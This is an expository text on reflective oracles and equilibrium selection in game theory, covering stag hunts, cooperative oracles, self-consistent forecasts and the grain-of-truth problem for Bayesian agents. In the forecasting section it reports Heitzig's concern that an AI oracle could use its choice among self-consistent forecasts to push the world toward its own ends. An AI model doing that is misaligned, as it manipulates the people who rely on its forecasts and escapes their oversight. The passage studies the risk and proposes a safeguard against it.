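Fallenstein and colleagues also derive oracles from equilibria. For certain finite sets of queries, they construct a game in which every Nash equilibrium yields an oracle that is reflective on that set. The mixed strategies of some players are the oracle's answer probabilities, and the other players exist only to keep the strategies aligned. Any algorithm that finds an equilibrium of this game therefore finds such an oracle. This makes the construction practical for small cases, but the choice of oracle then depends on the algorithm, since two algorithms may find different equilibria of the same game.

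### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues write a short program for an agent that uses a reflective oracle to maximize expected utility. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1.

1. A program *W*(*a*) computes what happens in the world if the agent takes action *a*. The programs of the other agents run inside *W* as ordinary parts of the world.
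2. A program *E* runs *W* for both actions, subtracts the utility of action 0 from that of action 1, adds 1 and divides by 2. The result lies between 0 and 1, and *E* outputs 1 with that probability.
3. The agent sends the oracle the query (*E*, 1/2) and takes the action that the oracle names.

*E* outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and less than half the time when action 0 does. A reflective oracle therefore returns the better action. If the two are equally good, *E* outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give any answer, since every answer is optimal for the agent.

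The agent avoids an infinite regress by asking the oracle what *E* would output instead of running *E*. It therefore halts after one call, even though *E* contains other agents that query the oracle about programs containing the first agent. The circular description is legitimate because programs can refer to their own source code by a standard technique. An agent with more than two actions compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

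*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why the agent can't just estimate both expected utilities and pick the larger. The oracle lets the agent estimate them as precisely as it likes, but this doesn't resolve exact ties. Such ties can't be dismissed as rare accidents, because every mixed equilibrium depends on them.

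When several such agents play the same game, each has its own program *E*ᵢ. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (*E*₁, 1/2), …, (*E*ₙ, 1/2). Being reflective on an agent's query means that the agent gives positive probability only to actions that are optimal against the others' programs, so it plays a best response. The agents are in equilibrium exactly when this holds for all of them.

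The theorem relies on the agents following *causal decision theory*, in which an agent evaluates an action by changing its own output and holding fixed everything the action does not cause. Such agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against a copy of themselves. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of that game, so every reflective oracle produces it. Matching pennies also has only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads half the time, so the choice of oracle makes no difference there either.

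### Three oracles for the stag hunt

In the stag hunt it does make a difference. Dividing the payoffs by 4 brings them into the required range: Stag gives 1 if both hunters choose it and 0 otherwise, and Hare always gives 3/4. Let action 1 be Stag. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability *s*, the expected utilities are *s* for Stag and 3/4 for Hare, so *E* outputs 1 with probability

(*s* − 3/4 + 1)/2 = (*s* + 1/4)/2.

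This exceeds 1/2 when *s* is above 3/4, the same threshold as before. Next, we try different oracles, each of which answers "Stag" to both hunters with the same probability *s*.

| Probability of answering "Stag" | Probability that *E* outputs 1 | Answer required | Consistent? | Payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | always Hare | yes | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | always Hare | no | – |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | anything | yes | 3 |
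| 0.9 | 0.575 | always Stag | no | – |
| 1 | 5/8 | always Stag | yes | 4 |

Letting the oracle answer the two hunters differently adds no further possibilities. If it answers "Stag" to the second hunter with probability below 3/4, it must always answer "Hare" to the first, and therefore also to the second. If the probability is above 3/4, it must always answer "Stag" to both. If the probability is exactly 3/4, the second hunter is randomizing, which is possible only if Stag and Hare are equally good for that hunter, so the first hunter must also choose Stag with probability 3/4. These three consistent sets of answers are the three equilibria of the stag hunt, and the hunters run the same programs in all three.

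In the battle of the sexes, the oracle also determines which player does better. If we divide the payoffs by 2 and let action 1 be A, the first player's *E* outputs 1 with probability (3*q* + 1)/4 when the second chooses A with probability *q*. The second player's *E* outputs 1 with probability 3*r*/4 when the first chooses A with probability *r*. Both probabilities equal 1/2 at *q* = 1/3 and *r* = 2/3, which gives the mixed equilibrium. Oracles that always answer A or always answer B are also consistent. The first player gets twice as much as the second if the oracle always answers A, and half as much if it always answers B.

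The modeller can narrow the choice of equilibrium unintentionally. If both players run the same program, which chooses between "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", they send the oracle the same query and it answers both with the same probabilities. If *s* is the probability of "my favourite", *E* outputs 1 with probability 1 − 3*s*/4. An oracle that always answers "my favourite" is inconsistent because *E* then outputs 1 only a quarter of the time, and one that never answers "my favourite" is inconsistent because *E* then always outputs 1. The only consistent value is *s* = 2/3, which is the mixed equilibrium. Sharing a program has the same effect here as the symmetry requirement that Harsanyi and Selten imposed deliberately.

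The agents reach Nash equilibria because separate calls to the oracle are independent. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* replaces the single oracle with a probability distribution over oracles, and requires each answer to be correct conditional on the oracle having given it. The resulting outcomes are the correlated equilibria, so there are even more equilibria to choose from.

### Where the choice of equilibrium enters

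The first place where an equilibrium is chosen is the existence proof. A modeller who writes "let *O* be a reflective oracle" has chosen an equilibrium for every game that the agents might play, without knowing which. Fallenstein and colleagues state that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. To show this, they set the answers to the agents' own queries to the equilibrium probabilities and use the stronger form of the existence theorem to supply the answers to all other queries. The prescribed answers also meet the two conditions, because they form an equilibrium.

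The same argument shows that an oracle's choice of equilibrium can be arbitrary. Two pairs of hunters can face identical payoffs but run trivially different programs, for example if one pair's programs include an extra instruction that does nothing. The two pairs then make different queries, so some reflective oracle gives answers that lead the first pair to play Stag and the second to play Hare. Harsanyi and Selten required a game to have the same solution wherever it arises, but a reflective oracle need not satisfy this requirement.

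Fallenstein had acknowledged the point before the paper appeared. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) is a forum post about reflective assignments, a forerunner of reflective oracles. A commenter asked whether different assignments correspond to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether bargaining problems such as the ultimatum game get "outsourced" to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that "the question of what equilibrium gets played gets outsourced to the oracle", but would not equate assignments with selection methods. Many assignments produce the same equilibrium in a given game, because each also contains information about many other things. And if two methods pick the same equilibrium, the assignment doesn't show which was used. For example, if Hare's payoff were only 1, payoff dominance and risk dominance would both select Stag, so an oracle that answered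 "Stag" would be consistent with either.

The ultimatum game shows that the form of the model affects how much the oracle determines. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. If each player commits to a complete plan in advance, any division can be a Nash equilibrium, because the second player's plan may be to reject any smaller offer. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the construction to games with many steps, in which the agents consult the oracle after every possible history. The agents then act optimally even in situations that never arise, which game theorists call *subgame perfection*. Such a responder accepts any positive offer, so the oracle can determine only the response to an offer of zero.

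Selection also enters when an agent is exactly indifferent between actions. The agents cannot randomize on their own when choosing an action, so any randomness in their choices that is not already in the world comes from the oracle. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, the first hunter is indifferent, so either answer from the oracle gives that hunter the same expected utility. But if the oracle answered "Stag" to the first hunter with probability 0.76 instead of 0.75, the second hunter's *E* would output 1 with probability 0.505. The oracle would then have to answer "Stag" to the second hunter every time, and consistency would force it to do the same for the first. The oracle therefore needs the exact mixture to keep the *other* hunter indifferent. One objection to mixed equilibria is that a player has no positive reason to randomize. These agents need no such reason, because they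 take whichever action the oracle names.

An oracle's freedom at ties can also support equilibria that game theorists would prefer to exclude. In the Up and Down game used earlier to explain trembling-hand perfection, the two actions are tied against a player who is certain to choose Down. An oracle that always answers "Down" therefore meets both conditions, and the agents play an equilibrium that trembling-hand perfection rules out.

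All of this assumes that the agents share one oracle. Suppose instead that the first hunter consults an oracle that always answers "Stag", and the second consults one that always answers "Hare". Both oracles are reflective, and each hunter's program would correctly maximize expected utility if both hunters used its oracle. But the first hunter gets 0 and the second gets 3, and their choices do not form an equilibrium. The two conditions make a single oracle's answers consistent with each other, but they don't make two oracles agree. The hunters coordinate because they share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as something that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. They call the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle critical and find it hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or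 the parts of a single mind.

### What the limit-computable oracle changes

The 2015 existence proof gives no procedure for finding an oracle that covers every query. Leike and colleagues give one. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but they prove that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though without any indication of how close the current guess is.

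The procedure first numbers all possible queries. At stage *k*, a *partial oracle* assigns an answer probability, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, to each of the first *k* queries. The procedure tests it by running the programs in those queries for *k* steps and adding up the probability that each has output 0 so far, and the probability that each has output 1. The partial oracle fails if any of its answers contradicts these totals. Because the totals only grow as *k* increases, a wrong answer may go undetected for many stages.

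When a partial oracle passes the test, the procedure moves to one that also covers the next query and changes the earlier answers by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If several candidates pass, the procedure is to "pick one". If none passes, it backtracks and tries another branch. The earlier existence theorem guarantees that some branch continues forever. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the procedure revises each stage only finitely often, and its choices eventually settle into a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle.

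In this construction, the numbering of the queries and the order in which the search tries candidates determine which equilibrium is played in the stag hunt. Suppose the first hunter's query (*E*₁, 1/2) is first on the list and the search always tries the lowest answers first. The search begins with 0, which stands for Hare, and never has to abandon it because a reflective oracle with this answer exists. Later stages can raise the answer by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2 in total, which is not enough to reach either of the other consistent values, 3/4 and 1. Both hunters therefore choose Hare.

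Suppose a different query comes first in the list. Let *N* be a program that runs the first hunter's program and outputs 1 if the hunter chooses Hare and 0 if the hunter chooses Stag. The search again tries 0 first, this time as the answer to (*N*, 1/2), and never has to abandon it, because a reflective oracle exists under which both hunters choose Stag. An oracle can answer 0 to this query only if the first hunter chooses Hare at most half the time under that oracle, which excludes the equilibrium in which both choose Hare. Only the order of the list has changed, not the payoffs or the search rule. Coding Hare as 1 and Stag as 0 in the original query would also exclude the Hare equilibrium.

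The order of programs in a list determines which equilibrium the procedure selects. The procedure uses payoffs only in the consistency test, which eliminates answers that are not equilibria. It never compares the 4 that each hunter gets from Stag with the 3 from Hare, or checks which choice is safer. Payoff dominance and risk dominance, by contrast, select equilibria for reasons that a player could consider and accept. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to programs with more than two possible outputs, and their search also picks any candidate that passes the test.

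Leike and colleagues wanted to show that reflective oracles are not hopelessly uncomputable, and any oracle is enough for that purpose. They were not trying to select good equilibria. The equilibrium their oracle picks in a stag hunt depends on an arbitrary numbering, so it does not predict what ideal agents would do. A modeller who wants the oracle to favour outcomes that are good for the agents has to add a rule for that, as Scott Garrabrant and three collaborators set out to do with a refinement called cooperative oracles.

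## Rules for choosing among consistent oracles

A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle chosen from the consistent ones because the agents that use it do well. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) introduces the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that each match the other's probability of cooperating. In effect, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, asks the oracle whether the other's probability of cooperating is higher, and cooperates if the answer is yes.

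Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. A player who cooperates with probability *p* against one who cooperates with probability *q* then gets 2*q* − *p* on average. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each gets *p*. Every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is consistent, because agents who copy each other have no more reason to change at 30 per cent than at 100 per cent. The definition of a reflective oracle allows all of these values, and Garrabrant wants a rule that picks *p* = 1, which both agents prefer.

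The rule cannot make best responders cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because they defect under every reflective oracle. Garrabrant uses optimality only to choose between fixed points, so the oracle must still answer truthfully and the agents must still follow their own programs. In the stag hunt, where best responders have three consistent oracles, the rule picks the one that answers "Stag", which builds payoff dominance into the oracle. Two pairs of hunters with trivially different programs will then both hunt the stag, which an arbitrary reflective oracle does not ensure.

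### The jailer problem

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no available alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. For the two copying agents, only full cooperation is Pareto optimal. But suppose we add a jailer who makes no decisions and gains whatever the two prisoners lose. The three payoffs then always sum to zero, so any change that helps one of them hurts another, and every value of *p* is Pareto optimal.

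A reflective oracle can't avoid such bystanders, because it answers questions about all programs. Garrabrant points out that for every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one. Requiring the oracle to be Pareto optimal for all of them therefore doesn't rule out any reflective oracles.

The remedy, in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, is to ignore players whom the participants in a game do not depend on. One player *depends on* another if their strategy or utility refers to what the other does, and dependence passes along chains. With oracles, referring to a player means asking the oracle about that player's program. A change from one consistent outcome to another is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for a given player if it meets three conditions:

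1. The player gets strictly more.
2. Nobody on whom the player depends gets less.
3. Everybody who does not depend on the player acts exactly as before.

An outcome is *stratified Pareto optimal* if no player has such an improvement. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer, and the jailer depends on both prisoners. Moving from half to full cooperation is an improvement for either prisoner, since the other prisoner also gains and the jailer's loss doesn't count. Moving back is not an improvement for the jailer, because it harms the prisoners and changes what they do. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimal outcome. Requiring unconnected players to act as before stops the oracle from improving one pair's stag hunt at the expense of players in an unrelated game.

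### When such an oracle exists

A stratified optimum always exists when there are finitely many players. To construct it, one starts with a group whose members depend only on each other, chooses a Pareto-optimal outcome for them from the consistent ones, fixes their actions, and moves on to the players who depend on them.

This procedure needs a starting point, which an infinite set of players may lack. Garrabrant imagines an line of players, endless in both directions, who each want to output 1 with the highest possible probability. Each player must use half the previous player's probability, unless that probability is zero, in which case any probability is allowed. Nonzero probabilities would double with each step backwards and eventually exceed 1, so in every consistent outcome all the players before some point are at zero. Any of those players could switch to probability 1 without affecting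 anyone earlier. Every consistent outcome therefore has a stratified improvement, and none is optimal.

Garrabrant solves this by accepting outcomes that are *almost* optimal for each player. An outcome is almost optimal for a player if outcomes with no improvement for that player come arbitrarily close to it. At least one consistent outcome is almost optimal for everybody. In the example, one such outcome has every player at zero, even though many improvements on it exist. The weaker standard matters only for endless chains like this one. Some reflective oracle is almost optimal for all players and fully optimal in every game with finitely many players who ask only about each other, which covers most of the games that game theorists study. *Distributed Cooperation* adds a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle produces, for any finite number of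 players and moves.

### A bystander with a tiny amount of power

A commenter on Garrabrant's post about stratified optima found a small change to the game that defeats the definition. Suppose the jailer must choose one prisoner to receive a bonus of one ten-billionth of a unit of utility. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on the jailer's action, so all three players depend on each other. The payoffs still sum to zero, and every value of *p* is again stratified Pareto optimal. Yet the prisoners seem to have as much reason as before to ignore the jailer. Garrabrant agreed, writing that "we have not successfully figured out how to deal with this".

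The jailer can gain a veto over any improvement even without the bonus. If a prisoner's program queries the oracle once about the jailer and discards the answer, the prisoner counts as depending on the jailer, and that is enough for the veto. Garrabrant had called this definition of dependence "clunky" from the start. An alternative definition could test whether a player's behaviour actually varies with another's, but that would not help with the tiny bonus, which does change payoffs. A notion of dependence that comes in degrees seems to be missing. Garrabrant planned a post on alternatives but stopped the series so that a coauthor could write a formal paper, and later reported having no intention of returning to the subject.

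### What cooperative oracles leave open

In the battle of the sexes, a cooperative oracle excludes the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. The cooperative condition doesn't determine whether both play A or both play B, since each outcome is best for one player. More generally, if finitely many players respond continuously to one another's probabilities, each Pareto-optimal point among their consistent outcomes has a cooperative oracle that produces it. The way conflicts of interest are resolved therefore remains as arbitrary as under an ordinary reflective oracle.

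An arbitrary choice can hurt a player who always cooperates. In *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, Garrabrant pairs such a player with an opponent whose only rule is never to cooperate more than the other does. The opponent may then cooperate with any probability *p*, which gives the opponent 2 − *p* and the other player 2*p* − 1. These outcomes range from (2, −1) to (1, 1), and all of them are Pareto optimal. In such cases, the post instructs readers to choose one arbitrarily.

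The same post lets players protect themselves by each specifying a *fair set*, the outcomes in which they do not feel exploited. The oracle must choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from those in everyone's fair set. Each player must have some acceptable response to anything the others do, and these responses must not have sudden gaps, so that Kakutani's theorem guarantees an outcome acceptable to all.

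Suppose, for example, that each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give them 1.1 and the other 0.8. They can't both get 1.1, and each insists that for every unit they fall short of it, the other must fall at least a tenth of a unit short of 0.8. The first player's condition is then *u*₂ ≤ 0.69 + 0.1*u*₁, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two payoffs, and the second player's condition is its mirror image. The best point satisfying both conditions is *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77. Each player gets 0.23 less than under full cooperation because their demands are incompatible, but they still reach a bargain.

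Cooperation does collapse under other demands. If one player copies the other's probability of cooperating, and the other cooperates with a probability one percentage point lower, the only consistent outcome is for both to defect, because any positive probability would have to be lower than itself. A cooperative oracle can't help here because it has only one consistent outcome to choose from. Fair sets therefore shift much of the selection problem from the oracle to the players, and Garrabrant says the question of how a player should define fairness is wide open.

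One could instead try to design agents for which the choice of oracle doesn't matter. An agent whose probability of cooperating is one percentage point higher than its opponent's, capped at 100 per cent, cooperates fully with a copy of itself under every reflective oracle. But it is slightly exploitable, since an opponent who cooperates 99 per cent of the time gets 1.01 while the agent gets 0.98. According to a comment under the bargaining post, this line of work began as an attempt to find an agent that cooperates with itself under any reflective oracle and can't be exploited even slightly, or to prove that no such agent exists.

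### Oracles for other solution concepts

Researchers have also modified reflective oracles without aiming for good outcomes. The modifications change which outcomes count as equilibria, and in the stag hunt they leave at least as many as before:

| Type of oracle | Possible outcomes in the stag hunt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reflective oracle | both Stag, both Hare, or each Stag with probability 3/4 |
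| Cooperative oracle | both Stag |
| Limit of oracles with noisy answers | the same three as the ordinary oracle |
| Shared random draw from several oracles | infinitely many correlated equilibria |
| Conditional oracle | both Stag, or infinitely many distributions worth 3 to each hunter |

Adding a little noise to every oracle call and letting the noise shrink to zero gives trembling-hand perfection. In the Up and Down game, this excludes the oracle that always answers "Down".

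A shared random draw produces correlated equilibria because each answer must be correct given that the oracle gave it. This result can fail if each answer only has to be correct against the other player's overall frequencies. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunters might choose Stag half the time, only the first a quarter of the time, and only the second the remaining quarter. Each hunter then chooses Stag 75 per cent of the time, so both actions appear to be worth 3 and every answer is acceptable. But the hunters miscoordinate so often that each averages 2.75, whereas each expects at least 3 in every Nash equilibrium.

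Conditional oracles are for agents that follow *evidential decision theory* (EDT), which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. With an ordinary reflective oracle, such an agent faces a selection problem even when it is alone. Suppose it can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and the oracle assigns probability 1 to its taking the five. The expected payoff of taking the ten is then conditional on an event with probability zero, so it is undefined and the oracle may report anything, including 0. If it reports 0, the agent takes the five, which makes the oracle's prediction correct. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* notes that several fixed points are possible here, and removes the bad one by treating certainty as the limit of cases in which the agent takes each bill with positive probability, since the estimate for the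 ten is accurate in all of those cases.

With two evidential agents, there are again multiple equilibria, even in games that previously had only one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents may defect or both may cooperate, because an agent may regard its own cooperation as evidence that the other cooperates.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The same problem arises when people consult a forecaster. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct once people have read it and acted on it, and there may be several such forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence events, since people ask for them in order to act on them. But Heitzig warns that an AI system that chooses among self-consistent forecasts could learn to use that choice to influence the world for its own ends, for instance to make the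 world easier to predict. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule, so that it has nothing to choose.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, so a high forecast helps the company and a low one harms it. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable, because announcing a slightly different one would move the probability of success even further from 0.8. Without a forecast, the probability of success is 0.4.

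It isn't enough to ask for the smallest set that contains the probability resulting from its own announcement. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose. Heitzig uses a stronger condition. A reader may narrow the reported set to any part of it and act on that part, or may disregard it altogether. The set must consist of exactly the probabilities that can result. In symbols, if *f*(*C*) is the probability of success after the report *C*, the condition is

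*C* = { *f*(*C′*) : *C′* ⊆ *C* }.

Because enlarging *C* can only add to the set on the right, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that the equation has a smallest solution, the *least fixed point*. The oracle reports this solution.

For the startup, one can build up the answer from nothing:

1. A reader may disregard the report, so the set must contain the baseline, 0.4.
2. A reader may act on 0.4 alone. In Heitzig's example this lowers the probability of success to about 0.31, so the set must contain 0.31 too.
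3. Acting on 0.31 gives about 0.23, acting on 0.23 gives about 0.17, and the sequence approaches 0.1, which reproduces itself.

If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig proves that the answer runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value this process reaches, provided that reactions are continuous, a higher forecast never lowers the probability, and the reaction to a range of forecasts stays within the range of reactions to the individual forecasts in it.

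### What the least-fixed-point rule assumes

The rule leaves the oracle no discretion, but its designer must still choose which sets the oracle may report and whether it should report the least fixed point at all. If the founder reacts only to the highest number in the set and the oracle may report any closed set, the answer is the separate points 0.4, 0.31, 0.23 and so on, together with 0.1, instead of the whole interval. As an alternative to the least fixed point, Heitzig defines an "even-handed" answer, the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. In a version of the example where wide ranges unsettle the founder, this answer runs from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the least fixed point contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Heitzig calls the decision between them a real modelling choice and leaves open which is better.

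The oracle also needs estimates of how people would react to reports it never makes. Heitzig proposes training a network to predict these reactions, rewarding it only for accuracy, and using a separate, fixed search procedure to find the answer. But outcomes are observed only for the report the oracle makes, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem.

The baseline, which is the startup's probability of success without a forecast, has the most influence on the answer. If it were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.79, and if it were 0.81, from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig argues that the self-consistent values on the other side of 0.8 can be left out because a reader who starts from the baseline would never arrive at them. This is reasonable when the baseline is a known fact about how people behave without a forecast.

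In a game, the baseline, meaning what the players would do without a forecast, may itself be in dispute. Suppose an oracle publicly forecasts how likely each hunter in the stag hunt is to choose Stag, and both hunters best-respond to the forecast. If they would choose Stag half the time without a forecast, the rule gives the interval from 0 to 0.5. Every number in it is below 3/4, so both hunters choose Hare. If they would choose Stag 80 per cent of the time, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1 and both choose Stag. In both cases the baseline, not the oracle, selects the equilibrium, much as the prior does in Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure. The even-handed answer avoids this by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1, but then the forecast doesn't help the hunters coordinate.

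## Bayesian agents: how priors and a common oracle fix where learning ends

The starting point can also decide the outcome when agents learn about each other from long experience. A *Bayesian* agent begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the others might be using. It revises these probabilities as it watches the others play, and always does what is best given its current beliefs. Long experience corrects the agent's predictions, but the agents' beliefs also shape the play they learn from, so different priors can lead to different equilibria.

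### Learning to predict the other players

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see everyone's past actions. Each player's prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. The players then eventually play approximately as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

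The proof begins by bounding a player's prediction errors. Suppose the player gives a prior weight of 1 per cent to the partner's true strategy, which doesn't randomize. Each time the player gives the partner's actual next move a probability below one half, the weight on the true strategy more than doubles. That weight never falls, because the true strategy always predicts correctly, and it can't exceed 100 per cent, so this can happen at most six times in the whole game. Meulemans and colleagues cite a general version that also covers strategies that randomize. If the true strategy has prior weight *w*, the expected total prediction loss is at most −log *w*.

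Once the forecasts are accurate, each player is responding optimally to what the others do. A player may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, since no evidence corrects that belief. Kalai and Lehrer show that, in their setting, some Nash equilibrium produces the same course of play despite such errors.

The theorem does not identify which equilibrium the players will reach, and a repeated game usually has many. Results called *folk theorems* show that if the players are patient, almost any payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone can arise in equilibrium. In the repeated stag hunt, the hunters might always choose Stag, always choose Hare, or both choose Stag one day and Hare the next.

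The grain of truth condition doesn't rule any of these out either. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every Nash equilibrium meets the condition if each player's prior contains only the strategies that the others use in that equilibrium. Such players have nothing to learn, because the outcome is already built into their priors.

### Grim triggers: a prior that decides between cooperation and defection

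The prior can also decide the outcome when the players do have something to learn. Kalai and Lehrer's example, which Leike and colleagues also use, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players consider only *grim trigger* strategies. A player with such a strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the partner defects, and then defects forever. The fixed round may be the first or any later one, or there may be none.

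Suppose each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the prior contains only two grim triggers, one that never defects first and one that defects from the start.

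| Player's own strategy | Total if the partner never defects first | Total if the partner defects from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 20 | 9 |
| Defect from the start | 12 | 10 |

If *p* is the prior probability that the partner never defects first, cooperating is worth 9 + 11*p* and defecting is worth 10 + 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 1/9. Two players who both start with a prior of 20 per cent cooperate forever, and two who both start at 10 per cent defect forever. Both pairs satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, learn to predict each other perfectly, and end up in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If one player starts at 20 per cent and the other at 10, the first cooperates once and gets 0, then both defect from then on, so the more pessimistic prior determines the outcome.

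With the full set of grim triggers, the prior can also determine when cooperation ends. A player who is confident that the partner will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9. Leike and colleagues conclude that two Bayesian players either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

### Why the grain of truth looked unattainable

The example works because the best response to any belief about grim triggers is another grim trigger. Leike and colleagues note that this is no longer true if one more strategy is added, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. After a round of mutual defection, a player who thinks the partner may be using tit-for-tat can gain by cooperating for a couple of rounds to find out. Neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat would cooperate at that point, so the best response lies outside the set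 of strategies that the partner considered possible.

Adding the missing strategy to the set doesn't solve the problem because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best response, which may then be missing too. Including every conceivable strategy also fails, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them positive probability. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

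Two results suggested that no interesting set could do this. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) proved that in many repeated games the following conditions, as Wyeth and colleagues summarize them, cannot all hold:

- Every player learns to predict the others.
- The set of strategies includes simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- For every randomized strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
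- Every player always has an almost optimal response within the set.

Matching pennies shows the difficulty. If both players used deterministic strategies and each learned to predict the other, each would choose the winning side of the coin in every round, which is impossible because only one player can win a round.

Nachbar's theorem covers games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who knows the opponent's strategy can always get more than any fixed action guarantees. It applies to the battle of the sexes because each action guarantees only 0, while a player who knows the partner's strategy can always get at least 2/3. It does not apply to the stag hunt because Hare guarantees 3, and a player whose partner chooses Hare can get no more than 3. It excludes the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is always better, which is why the grim triggers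 could succeed there.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) found another obstacle by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. Exact ties between actions then have probability zero, so the players of matching pennies stop randomizing. They either fail to predict each other or don't exploit an opponent they can predict.

### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

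Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle.

1. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with access to random bits and one particular oracle. This includes all computable strategies. If a program sometimes runs for ever without choosing an action, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the actions, so every program defines a complete strategy.
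2. One can list all these programs and give each a positive weight. The resulting mixture is itself a strategy in the set.
3. An agent that uses the mixture as its forecast of each other player can compare its own actions by querying the oracle. Its best response is therefore in the set as well.
4. Every agent thus gives positive probability to what the others actually do.

By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian agents with such priors approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know. Leike and colleagues built on the same idea in 2016 but proved convergence only for agents that explore at random. Wyeth and colleagues prove it for purely Bayesian agents.

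The new result doesn't contradict Nachbar's, because the set contains randomized strategies that no deterministic member can imitate in the required way, which violates the third condition in the list. Foster and Young's argument fails because the oracle can restore exact ties. The oracle determines how programs that never halt count in the mixture, and Wyeth and colleagues argue that this is enough to make the two actions in matching pennies exactly equal in value.

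The convergence theorem concerns only the long run. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to follow any Nash equilibrium before then. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock might sensibly choose paper instead of randomizing.

Bayesian reasoning is not enough when the agents don't know the game in advance. Leike and colleagues explain that if one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent may avoid the actions that would have corrected its prior. Both papers therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent randomly draws one hypothesis about its surroundings from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The papers prove that in any computable game, the probability that each of these agents is playing an almost optimal response approaches 1. The agents need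 not know at the start that other agents exist.

Meulemans and colleagues note that such exploration can leave an agent incapacitated. Every strategy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything, so an agent may meet the theorem's standard because it has incapacitated itself. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium is played. In a repeated stag hunt, it allows both hunters to settle on Stag or both on Hare, and because they act on random draws, the same priors may lead to different equilibria on different occasions.

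### What the common oracle contributes

Wyeth and colleagues regard Nash equilibrium as a natural result of Bayesian learning in repeated games, if it is natural for all the players to have the same reflective oracle. The agents may have different priors, but they must share the oracle because an agent with a different one might use a strategy that no program could carry out with the others' oracle. The others' priors might then assign that strategy zero probability.

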